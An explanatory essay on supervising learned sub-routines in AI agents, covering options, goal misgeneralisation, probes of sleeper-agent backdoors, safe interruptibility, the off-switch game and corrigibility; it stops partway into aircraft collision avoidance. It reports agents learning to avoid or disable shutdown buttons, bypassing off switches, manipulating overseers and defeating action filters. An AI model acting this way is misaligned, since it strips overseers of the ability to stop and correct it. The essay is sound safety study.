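# Human oversight of learned sub-routines in AI agents that act unobserved

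## What a learned sub-routine is and what its supervisor needs

A learned sub-routine is a reusable, multi-step course of action that an AI agent acquired through training or experience and can start as a unit. Robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents that work on computers all run such routines, often unobserved. The people responsible for these agents have to find out what the routines do, change them when they go wrong, and stop them in time.

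When the owner of a household robot tells it to clear the table, the owner sets the task but not the steps. The robot therefore picks an intermediate result to aim for, such as fetching the cup. This is a sub-goal, whether or not anyone has named it. To reach it, the robot uses a learned sub-routine, in this case a grasp it learned from examples, in which it extends its arm, closes the gripper around the cup and lifts. The controller is whatever turns the current situation into the arm's next movement. It can be a program written by an engineer or a trained neural network. The supervisor is the owner or whoever else is responsible for the robot.

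Laboratories already build robots this way. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a high-level model issues short commands in ordinary language to a table-clearing robot, and a learned low-level controller carries them out. In one comparison, a human expert typed the commands instead, so the researchers could measure how much the low-level controller alone limited the robot's performance. In *MemJev* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model decides which of three cups to pick up and names it in a sub-goal. A separate network, trained on episodes in which people steered the arm by remote control, then picks up that cup. In both robots, a person can read the sub-goal, but there is no written description of how the gripper closes.

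### Policies and options

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes it in discrete time steps. At each step the agent perceives the state s of its surroundings and takes an action a. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward, and a new state. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The cup-picking network in *MemJev* learned from human demonstrations, but it is also a policy because it takes in a situation and outputs an action.

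A single time step is a poor unit for thinking about a cleared table. Clearing one may take thousands of motor commands, and a supervisor cares about perhaps ten events. Sutton and colleagues therefore introduced the option, a formal model of a sub-routine with three parts. For the cup they might look like this:

- The start set I contains the states in which the routine may begin. Here these are the states with a cup in view and within reach and with nothing in the gripper.
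- The policy π chooses the movements while the routine runs. Here it is the trained network that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands.
- The stopping probability β(s) is the chance that the routine ends on arriving in state s. Here it is 1 when the gripper holds the cup clear of the table, 1 when the cup has rolled out of reach, and 0 in between.

The agent may select the option only in a state in I. The policy then supplies an action and the environment moves to a new state. The option then stops with probability β; otherwise, the policy supplies another action. When the option stops, the agent selects its next one, perhaps "put the cup in the sink".

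In its simplest form, β depends only on the current state, so it cannot end a grasp merely because the grasp has gone on too long. Sutton and colleagues handle this with a wider class of options whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the routine began, which lets a designer add a timeout. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares a hard limit of H steps with a constant stopping probability of 1/H per step. The constant probability gives the same expected duration and is mathematically more convenient, but it sets no upper bound. With H set to 100, about one run in twenty would still be going after 300 steps.

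Researchers also often leave out parts of the definition. Klissarov and colleagues note that many methods let an option start in any state, or end it after a fixed number of steps. This simplifies learning, but it discards the two parts a supervisor would most like to have, since I limits where a routine can start and β limits how long it can run.

Options give the supervisor a shorter account of what the agent did. Hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of decisions, and Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow a robot at the level of "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" and give corrective feedback there. They also note that not every method yields routines a person can interpret, and even a clear name is not evidence of what a routine does. But people can look inside an option and alter it, because it is made of ordinary actions. Sutton and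 colleagues contrast this with earlier theory, which treated long actions as indivisible units, and show that interrupting an option partway can help.

### Two ways of acting without observation

"Unobserved" can mean that nobody is watching the agent or that the agent is not observing its surroundings. These problems have different remedies, so here the word means only that no person is watching while a routine runs. When the agent does not observe its surroundings, its execution is called open-loop, meaning that it carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance and ignores new observations. In closed-loop execution, the agent chooses each action from a fresh observation, as options do by definition. Sutton and colleagues use the term "macro-operator" for a fixed sequence of actions that runs to the end regardless of what happens.

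A routine can be unobserved, open-loop, both or neither. If the owner stands in the kitchen while the robot follows the cup with its camera, the grasp is neither. If the owner goes to bed and the robot carries on in the same way, the grasp is unobserved but closed-loop. If the robot photographs the table once and then plays back a stored movement, the grasp is open-loop even with the owner a metre away, and the owner may see the cup tip over while the arm continues as planned. If the robot does this while the owner is asleep, the grasp is both, and neither a person nor a sensor reading can interrupt the movement before the cup breaks.

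An agent is often open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another. The table-clearing robot in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) gets a list of pushes and grasps from a vision-language model and carries out the whole list without replanning after each step. It completed the task in five of ten trials. That is too few trials for a reliable rate, and the result does not show whether the failures came from poor grasps or outdated plans. But a list made at the start cannot account for a cup that a push has since moved. Many robot policies do something similar on a smaller scale, issuing a short batch of movements at a time.

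Better sensors would help the open-loop robot, but its sleeping owner still wouldn't know what it was doing. The owner could find out from a camera on the kitchen wall, which wouldn't affect how the arm moves.

### Hand-written and learned controllers

Suppose an engineer writes the grasp by hand as four steps: move the gripper until the wrist camera detects a rim, lower it four centimetres, close it until the force sensor reads two newtons, and lift. A colleague can read those steps, ask why the force is two newtons, and compare the program with a written specification. A learned grasp is harder to check because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The learned grasp is a very long list of weights, and no single weight corresponds to the rim or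 the force.

The learned grasp has no written specification, and its training set is the closest substitute. Whether it treats a glass vase as a cup depends on which objects the demonstrators picked up and how the network generalises from them. The lack of a written specification makes the grasp harder to supervise, but it is also why developers use learning. Nobody has a satisfactory written rule for picking up any cup at any angle in any light, whereas collecting a few thousand demonstrations is tedious but feasible.

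Engineers also repair hand-written and learned sub-routines differently. If two newtons is too weak in a hand-written routine, the engineer changes the number and can trace every line that uses it. Klissarov and colleagues compare an agent's sub-routines to software functions, which programmers can update and debug without thinking about the whole program. But the usual repair for a trained network is more training, which changes many weights at once and may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Barez and colleagues note that unwelcome habits of language models, such as flattering the user or collecting reward without doing the job, often arise in this later training. They also warn that the parts of a network that carry out a computation can change while the computation stays the same. An explanation checked on one version of a network may therefore not fit a later one.

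Retraining can also fail to remove the behaviour it was meant to replace. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Although training had never involved such a choice, a simple ranking of the objects, fitted for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting. Agents still favoured features of their original goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them, and reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. These were tiny networks in eight-by-eight mazes, so the figures can't be applied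 to a household robot, but the results do show that retraining an agent is weak evidence that its old behaviour has gone.

Both hand-written and learned controllers can fail on inputs nobody tested. The hand-written grasp will close on anything its rim detector accepts, including the edge of a bowl or a child's hand, and its author may not have considered either. An engineer can read the code to see what the program will do in a given situation, but someone has to think of that situation first. People can also misjudge which routines an agent needs. As Klissarov and colleagues note, a badly chosen set of hand-designed routines can slow an agent's learning or rule out the best behaviour. They give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where a push and a jiggle would have worked. The same problem applies to any fixed skill, whether an engineer wrote it or a network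 learned it. A learned controller may well handle a cup shape that would defeat the program, but its failures can be harder to trace. An engineer can usually find the line that made the program fail, while a network may have no equivalent place to look.

Each part of an option can separately be a network or ordinary code, so a robot arm can have a learned π with a hand-written I and β. The supervisor can then read in the code where a movement may begin and when it must end, but not how the arm will move.

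### Why a learned sub-goal can differ from the intended one

So far, the routine has pursued the goal its designers intended and sometimes failed. It can also competently pursue a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the general argument, which starts from what training selects for. A learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights to raise its score on the training examples. The score depends on the network's output, so whatever produced the output, including any goal the network may represent internally, affects the score only through the output.

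Hubinger and colleagues study networks that search through possible plans and pick the one that does best by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective; the base objective is the score the programmers chose. Training picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ does best on the base objective, while π_θ is itself the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. Selecting on the base objective does not rule out any mesa-objective that produces high-scoring behaviour during training.

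In their lamp example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent earns reward for light. An agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses behave identically, so training cannot select for one over the other. In another of their examples, similar to the table-clearing robot, a cleaning robot aims at getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. It will clean floors well until it finds an easier source of dust, such as a potted plant.

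Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why training would settle on a stand-in such as "dust in the bag". The stand-in saves computation, because the network doesn't have to compute each time how its actions affect the real objective. It often has a shorter description. Training that improves a network in small steps may also find the stand-in earlier, since it requires fewer other abilities to be in place.

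"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also considers when training would produce a network that searches. In its toy model, the training process has P units of optimisation to use across N different situations. Producing a network that can do x units of search itself takes f(x) units, and the rest go into tuning, spread over all the situations. Each situation therefore receives (P − f(x))/N + x. The best x is the one at which one more unit of internal search takes N more units of training, so more varied situations favour more internal search. The paper calls the model simple and its assumptions questionable. It takes the view that systems existing at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

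The experiments that followed did not require learned search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skill carries over to new situations but its goal does not. It happened even though the reward was correct throughout.

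The agent's behaviour was consistent with having learned either "go right" or "go to the wall". To test which it was, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the part of the system that had learned to estimate future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two components tracked different wrong things, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

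In another of their games, an agent came to pursue a sub-goal for its own sake. The agent is rewarded for opening chests and needs a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key makes sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

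A success rate can hide all this. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the coins were on the way, and better dodging might account for the difference, so the standard agent's rate need not mean that it had partly learned the goal.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, explains why rare exceptions may not correct the agent. With returns scaled to run from 0 to 1, let α be the fraction of training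 situations in which the true goal and the stand-in call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far training may fall short of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere can count as fully trained. Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result, so an agent that ignores the coin keeps meeting levels where it loses the reward by doing so. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation, up to a small error, within the range of situations the adversary can build. In their experiments it made the failure less common without always removing it. The method also requires a reward that stays reliable in unusual situations and a way to generate those situations, and designers of a kitchen robot cannot generate every kitchen.

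### Activations, probes and interventions

Researchers cannot tell these goals apart from behaviour in familiar situations, so they also look inside the network. While it processes an input, a neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from them, such as whether the robot is about to grasp a cup or a vase. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy only establishes a correlation. To test whether the network uses the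 information, they need to intervene by deliberately changing the activations or weights. For example, they can erase the direction defined by the probe's weights, copy in its value from another input, or add more of it, and then check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

A probe can read a value accurately from a model's activations without finding the direction the model uses to answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. An ordinary least-squares probe had a reading error of 0.067, against 0.251 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. The paper then tested each probe's direction by copying the value along it from one person's activations into another's, to see whether the model's answer would move towards the first person's decade. The error in the decade was 13.7 with no intervention, 13.7 with the ordinary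 probe's direction and 7.1 with the penalised probe's. The ordinary probe did worse on this test because it weights each direction by its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Where activations hardly vary, the divisor is close to zero, so a chance correlation receives an enormous weight. The penalty limits this by adding a constant to the divisor.

A probe can still serve as an alarm without any claim about causes. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger such as the year 2024 appeared. A linear probe built from unrelated questions and answers distinguished inputs containing the trigger from normal ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. However, the misbehaviour was planted and left a strong signal in the activations. Misbehaviour that arose by accident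 might leave a weaker signal.

Interventions also have weaknesses. If erasing a concept changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of it, as Barez and colleagues caution. Adding a direction to steer behaviour often works, but the effect depends on the layer, the strength and the kind of input. It can also set off an unintended feature elsewhere, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). For example, an intervention that makes the robot gentler with cups might also make it slower to let go of knives.

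### Verify, correct, control

Three questions apply to every agent considered from here on, from aircraft to office assistants.

Verifying a routine means establishing what it does, including in situations its training did not cover. For the cup, this means knowing whether the grasp responds to cups or to white objects on the left of the table. Successful grasps are poor evidence if every cup in the trials was white and stood on the left. Better evidence comes from trials that distinguish the two explanations, or from intervening on the network and checking the result against a prediction made beforehand.

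Correcting a routine means changing it in a way that lasts. A supervisor can try to do this by editing a line, retraining on new examples or altering activations. The attempt succeeds if the change holds in other kitchens and after the next round of training, and if the robot can still pick up a plate.

To control a routine is to limit or stop it while it runs. The start set and the stopping rule provide some control if someone has written them carefully. So does a monitor, a program or model that watches an agent's actions, reasoning or activations and raises an alarm, provided that someone or something can act on the alarm in time to prevent harm. Control requires the least understanding from the supervisor. The owner can cut the power to a robot arm without knowing anything about how it grasps, but doing so could spill a full cup if the arm is holding one.

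## Stopping a routine before it finishes

An agent that observes its surroundings at every step can keep checking whether its current routine is still worth finishing, so it can stop more selectively than a power cut would. Theorists first studied agents that interrupt themselves, and later studied agents that a person can stop with a button. Human interruption is harder to handle because the agent may learn to avoid being stopped, or may expect to do better with the button disabled.

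### An agent that interrupts itself

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent doesn't lower its own expected discounted reward if it drops an option whenever choosing again looks better. At each step, the agent compares Q(s, o) with V(s). Q(s, o) is the sum of discounted rewards it expects from state s if it carries option o to its normal end and then goes on choosing options by its usual rule. V(s) is the sum it expects if it drops o now and applies the usual rule at once. If Q(s, o) is smaller than V(s), the agent drops o. The option keeps its start set and policy, but its stopping probability β becomes 1 in states where this is true.

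Suppose the cup rolls behind the kettle while the arm is reaching for it. Finishing the reach and carrying on from there is worth 3. Choosing again, which probably means going for the plate, is worth 5, so the agent switches and gains 2.

Interrupting never lowers the expected total. Suppose the agent can interrupt only its first option and behaves as before afterwards. Runs that never reach an interruption point are unchanged. In the other runs, the agent gets V(s) instead of Q(s, o), and it interrupts only when V(s) is larger. This change therefore cannot lower the expected total, and the same reasoning applies to each later option. The expected total strictly rises from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption point. The agent doesn't have to take every opportunity to interrupt, so the guarantee holds even if it knows Q for only some states.

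Interrupting a routine can greatly reduce the number of steps an agent needs. In one simulation, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. The agent needs 600 steps if it must reach every landmark on its route, and 474 if it can switch controllers early and cut the corners. An agent free to choose every small movement would need 425. In another simulation, one controller brings a moving mass to rest at position 1 and a second brings it to rest at position 2. Going from 0 to 2 takes more than 200 steps if the first controller has to finish, and 121 if the agent can switch while the mass is still moving. Interruption adds little computation, since planning has already produced the values used to decide when to switch.

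But "worse" here means worse by the agent's own values. If the reward counts cleared objects, the robot will let go of a cup because a plate is quicker to clear, but not because the cup belonged to the owner's grandmother. The proof also assumes that the values are correct. An agent whose value estimates are as wrong as the CoinRun agent's might abandon a useful detour to the coin. An open-loop routine cannot use the rule because it makes no new observations for the comparison.

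### What an agent learns from being stopped

A person who can stop a routine can supply the judgement that the reward leaves out. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) use a warehouse robot to show how interrupting an agent can change what it learns. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside now earn 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay in and sort. The designers set the reward correctly and the person was right to step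 in, but the interruptions taught the robot to prefer the less valuable task. The same process could teach a more capable agent to disable the button that shuts it down.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. An interruption scheme resembles an option. A function I marks the situations in which to interrupt, and a substitute policy takes over, for example by stepping back from a cliff edge or, in a test aircraft, by handing the controls to a safety pilot. A parameter θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. At each step, the agent follows the substitute policy with probability θI and its own policy otherwise.

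An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Maximising reward does not guarantee this. Orseau and Armstrong construct a small environment with a discount rate of 0.5, in which the best uninterrupted policy is worth 2. That policy passes through a state where interruptions happen, and its value falls below 1.75 once the probability of interruption there reaches 0.5. A policy that never enters that state is worth 1.8. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore avoid the state where a person can stop it.

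Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step they move the entry for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state.
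- Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next.

Suppose a person shuts down the warehouse robot just after it goes outside. Q-learning updates the value of going outside using the value of the best action available there, carrying a box, so the shutdown doesn't affect the update. Sarsa uses the value of shutting down instead, so each shutdown lowers the estimated value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing a′, the next action in Sarsa's update, from the robot's own policy, even when the interruption forced a different action.

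The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action. A button that always worked could prevent the agent from trying some actions, so θ, the probability that a button press works, has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule the proofs allow is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. After a million steps θ is about 0.93, so the agent would follow its own policy in roughly one in fourteen of the steps when the button is pressed. A smaller numerator makes this rarer, but it is still a drawback for a robot working near a child's hand.

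Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms, including those that search directly for a high-scoring policy, could be made safe in this way. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that such methods, such as evolution strategies, do respond to interruptions. They can favour policies that avoid intervention by hiding or disabling the switch. If the supervisor inspects the network's activations before letting it proceed, they can favour networks that merely look acceptable. The paper cites earlier work in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

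Q-learning has neither incentive, whatever rule the supervisor uses to change its actions. However, it also ignores changes that it should avoid. For example, it does not learn to protect a motor from damage, because it treats the damage like any other cause of a difference between the chosen action and the executed one.

Safe interruptibility helps people control an agent but does not correct its goal. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward. If the reward is wrong, the agent goes back to pursuing the wrong goal as soon as the interruption ends.

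### The off-switch game

An agent that plans ahead may know about its off switch before anyone has used it, and then has to choose whether to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study that choice in *The Off-Switch Game*, with one robot, one person and one proposed action. The action is worth u to the person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it has only a probability distribution over u. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

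A person who knows u and judges correctly allows the action when u is positive and blocks it when u is negative. Waiting for that person's decision therefore has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)], compared with E[u] for acting at once and 0 for not acting. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

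If a robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting for a person to allow or block the action has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks it if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch working and waiting rather than acting at once, even though the action is probably good by its own estimate.

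Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

Waiting for a person's decision is better than acting at once only if ε, the chance that the person decides wrongly, is below 0.4. The robot has no reason to prefer waiting if the person cannot see what the routine is doing. If the person guesses, ε is near 0.5 and waiting is worth about 1, about half as much as acting. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and if they block everything, it is worth 0.

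Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err less when more is at stake. The person lets the action through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)). This β is a measure of human error, unrelated to the stopping probability of an option. At β = 0 the person never errs, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. In the example above, an error rate of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 25. If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the robot's next best choice is

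Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with u, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision tracks the value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. The paper's example of a case where the second term is larger is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can already determine what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

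A designer might try to strengthen a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off by making it less certain of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this works up to a point. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and more uncertainty than that leads it to choose badly, especially when it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

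### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

An error rate is a crude way to describe a person who cannot see a routine, because that person may reason well from too little information and may know things the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person and the agent separate observations. Both still want the same outcome, and the person is fully rational.

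In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
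| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. With refusals counted as 0, the average over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well. So even an agent that shares the person's interests exactly will sometimes bypass the off switch.

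It seems natural to respond by telling the person more, but this can reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the average payoff is highest if the agent asks every time. The person agrees only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the full number, the average payoff is highest if the agent runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The person then knows that every request concerns type B and refuses only on version 1.0, where the loss would be 5. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, and the agent asks half as often. If the agent still asked every time, the better-informed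 person would get an average of only 7/6.

Asking is a signal here, and the extra information changes which signal is most useful. Garber and colleagues show that the effect doesn't depend on signalling alone, because it persists when the person draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, which could give the agent a reason to withhold it. Making the agent less informed or letting it send more messages can also reduce deference. In one construction, a single additional message takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking.

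If the person knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can report its whole observation, there is always an optimal arrangement in which the agent defers every time. There is no such guarantee if the person sees only a partial log of an unobserved routine, and adding detail to that log may make the agent defer less often.

In this model the agent maximises the person's payoff, so its refusal to ask benefits the person. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and that an agent that bypasses the switch to maximise such a function is a concern. Each of their examples involves a single decision with no penalty for asking, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

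### Corrigibility

The off-switch game concerns one act of deference. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had earlier set broader requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and it ensures that any new subsystem it creates also has these properties. An inbox agent that kept working after its user told it to stop would fail the first requirement, whatever its reasons.

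"Corrigibility" studies an agent with a shutdown button. In the obvious design, the agent follows its normal goal, which the programmers have specified imperfectly, until someone presses the button, and then switches to a goal that rewards shutting down. If shutdown scores lower than normal work, the agent gains by preventing the press. If shutdown scores higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

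A technique called utility indifference balances the two. When someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

The agent now expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. It shuts down when told to. Until then, it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, much as Q-learning ends up acting as though interruptions had stopped.

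That false certainty can lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because it considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin now lands heads. So it builds the arm, even though the coin is still as likely to land tails as before.

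Their other counterexample is more directly relevant to learned sub-routines. The agent is about to write software for the heavy machinery on a building site. With slightly more effort, it could make the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button. It won't, because even a small effort costs some U_N, and the correction f cancels whatever U_S would deduct for a runaway crane. The agent itself would stop on command, but the routines it had started would continue. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, presented Orseau and Armstrong's result as a new approach to corrigibility. But an agent that learns to ignore interruptions has no evident reason to keep the shutdown button working either.

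Even an agent that would comply with an order to stop needs a definition of stopping. Soares and colleagues point out that halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while safely dismantling a half-finished building might keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about the goal, later the basis of the off-switch game, would make an agent corrigible. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces that. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If horrified people then tried to switch it off, it would probably resist, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right goal.

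The "fully updated deference" argument develops this objection. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which produced the off-switch game. A robot defers because the person's decision contains information about u. If it can get that information another way, it can bypass the switch, investigate, and then act only if the action is good. In the worked example, investigating yields 6 − c, where c is the utility lost by investigating, and waiting yields 6 − 10ε. If the person errs one time in ten, the robot prefers to investigate whenever c is below 1. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further use for the person's answer. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged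 this gap in their model, where the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective.

Defenders of the approach reply that such a robot may be right. If it has worked out what the person wants, and serves those wants more reliably than the person's own decisions would, overruling it would leave the person worse off. The robot does harm only if it has learned the wrong thing, and then the fault lies in its starting assumptions or its reasoning. The critics largely agree about where the fault lies, but they want an off switch because designers may get those assumptions wrong. Suppose the true value of an action is −10, but the robot never considered the possibility that makes the action harmful and has become certain that the value is +10. If the chance of human error is ε, the robot expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − ε) from waiting. Any chance of human error is therefore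 enough to make it act, and it will attribute the person's objection to such an error.

A more modest reply is that full updating may be a long way off. The robot does better by deferring while it still has much to learn and the person is easy to consult and fairly reliable. The robot might also learn early on that people want to be able to stop it, and that could be enough even without a complete account of their values. Both replies depend on what the person can contribute, so they are weakest for a routine that runs unobserved, where the agent has the sensor readings and the person may not even know there is a decision to make.

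Other proposals give the agent different preferences about shutdown itself. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends agents that aim to be shut down, and argues that they can be designed not to manipulate people into pressing the button, the failure Soares and colleagues predicted. A proposal from 2025 would train agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent might prefer one hour of good work to one hour of bad work, but would have no preference between an hour of work and a day of it. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how likely it is to be stopped early when choosing what to do, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. The proof assumes the agent already has these preferences, but developers would have to instil them through training, which can go wrong even when the reward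 is right, as it did with Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent.

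## Learned controllers in aircraft: proofs before flight and limits during it

Aircraft engineers try to establish what a controller will do before a flight, and during the flight a pilot or a second, simpler controller can take over. Neither safeguard relies on the controller's preferences. Engineers have built collision avoidance as written rules, as a computed table and as a set of neural networks, so comparing the versions shows what changes when the controller is a network.

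### Rules, a table and 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS II, a system that engineers developed in response to mid-air collisions. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until the closest approach. If that time falls below a threshold, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers chose the thresholds and wrote the conditions for each instruction by hand, so an investigator can trace why the system instructed a crew to climb.

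For the newer ACAS X family, engineers model how aircraft move and how sensors err, and set penalties for collisions, alerts and changes of direction, instead of writing the instructions themselves. An algorithm called dynamic programming then calculates a long-run score for every instruction in every situation and stores the scores in a table. Engineers can look up any entry, but to understand why it has that value they must examine the model and the penalties.

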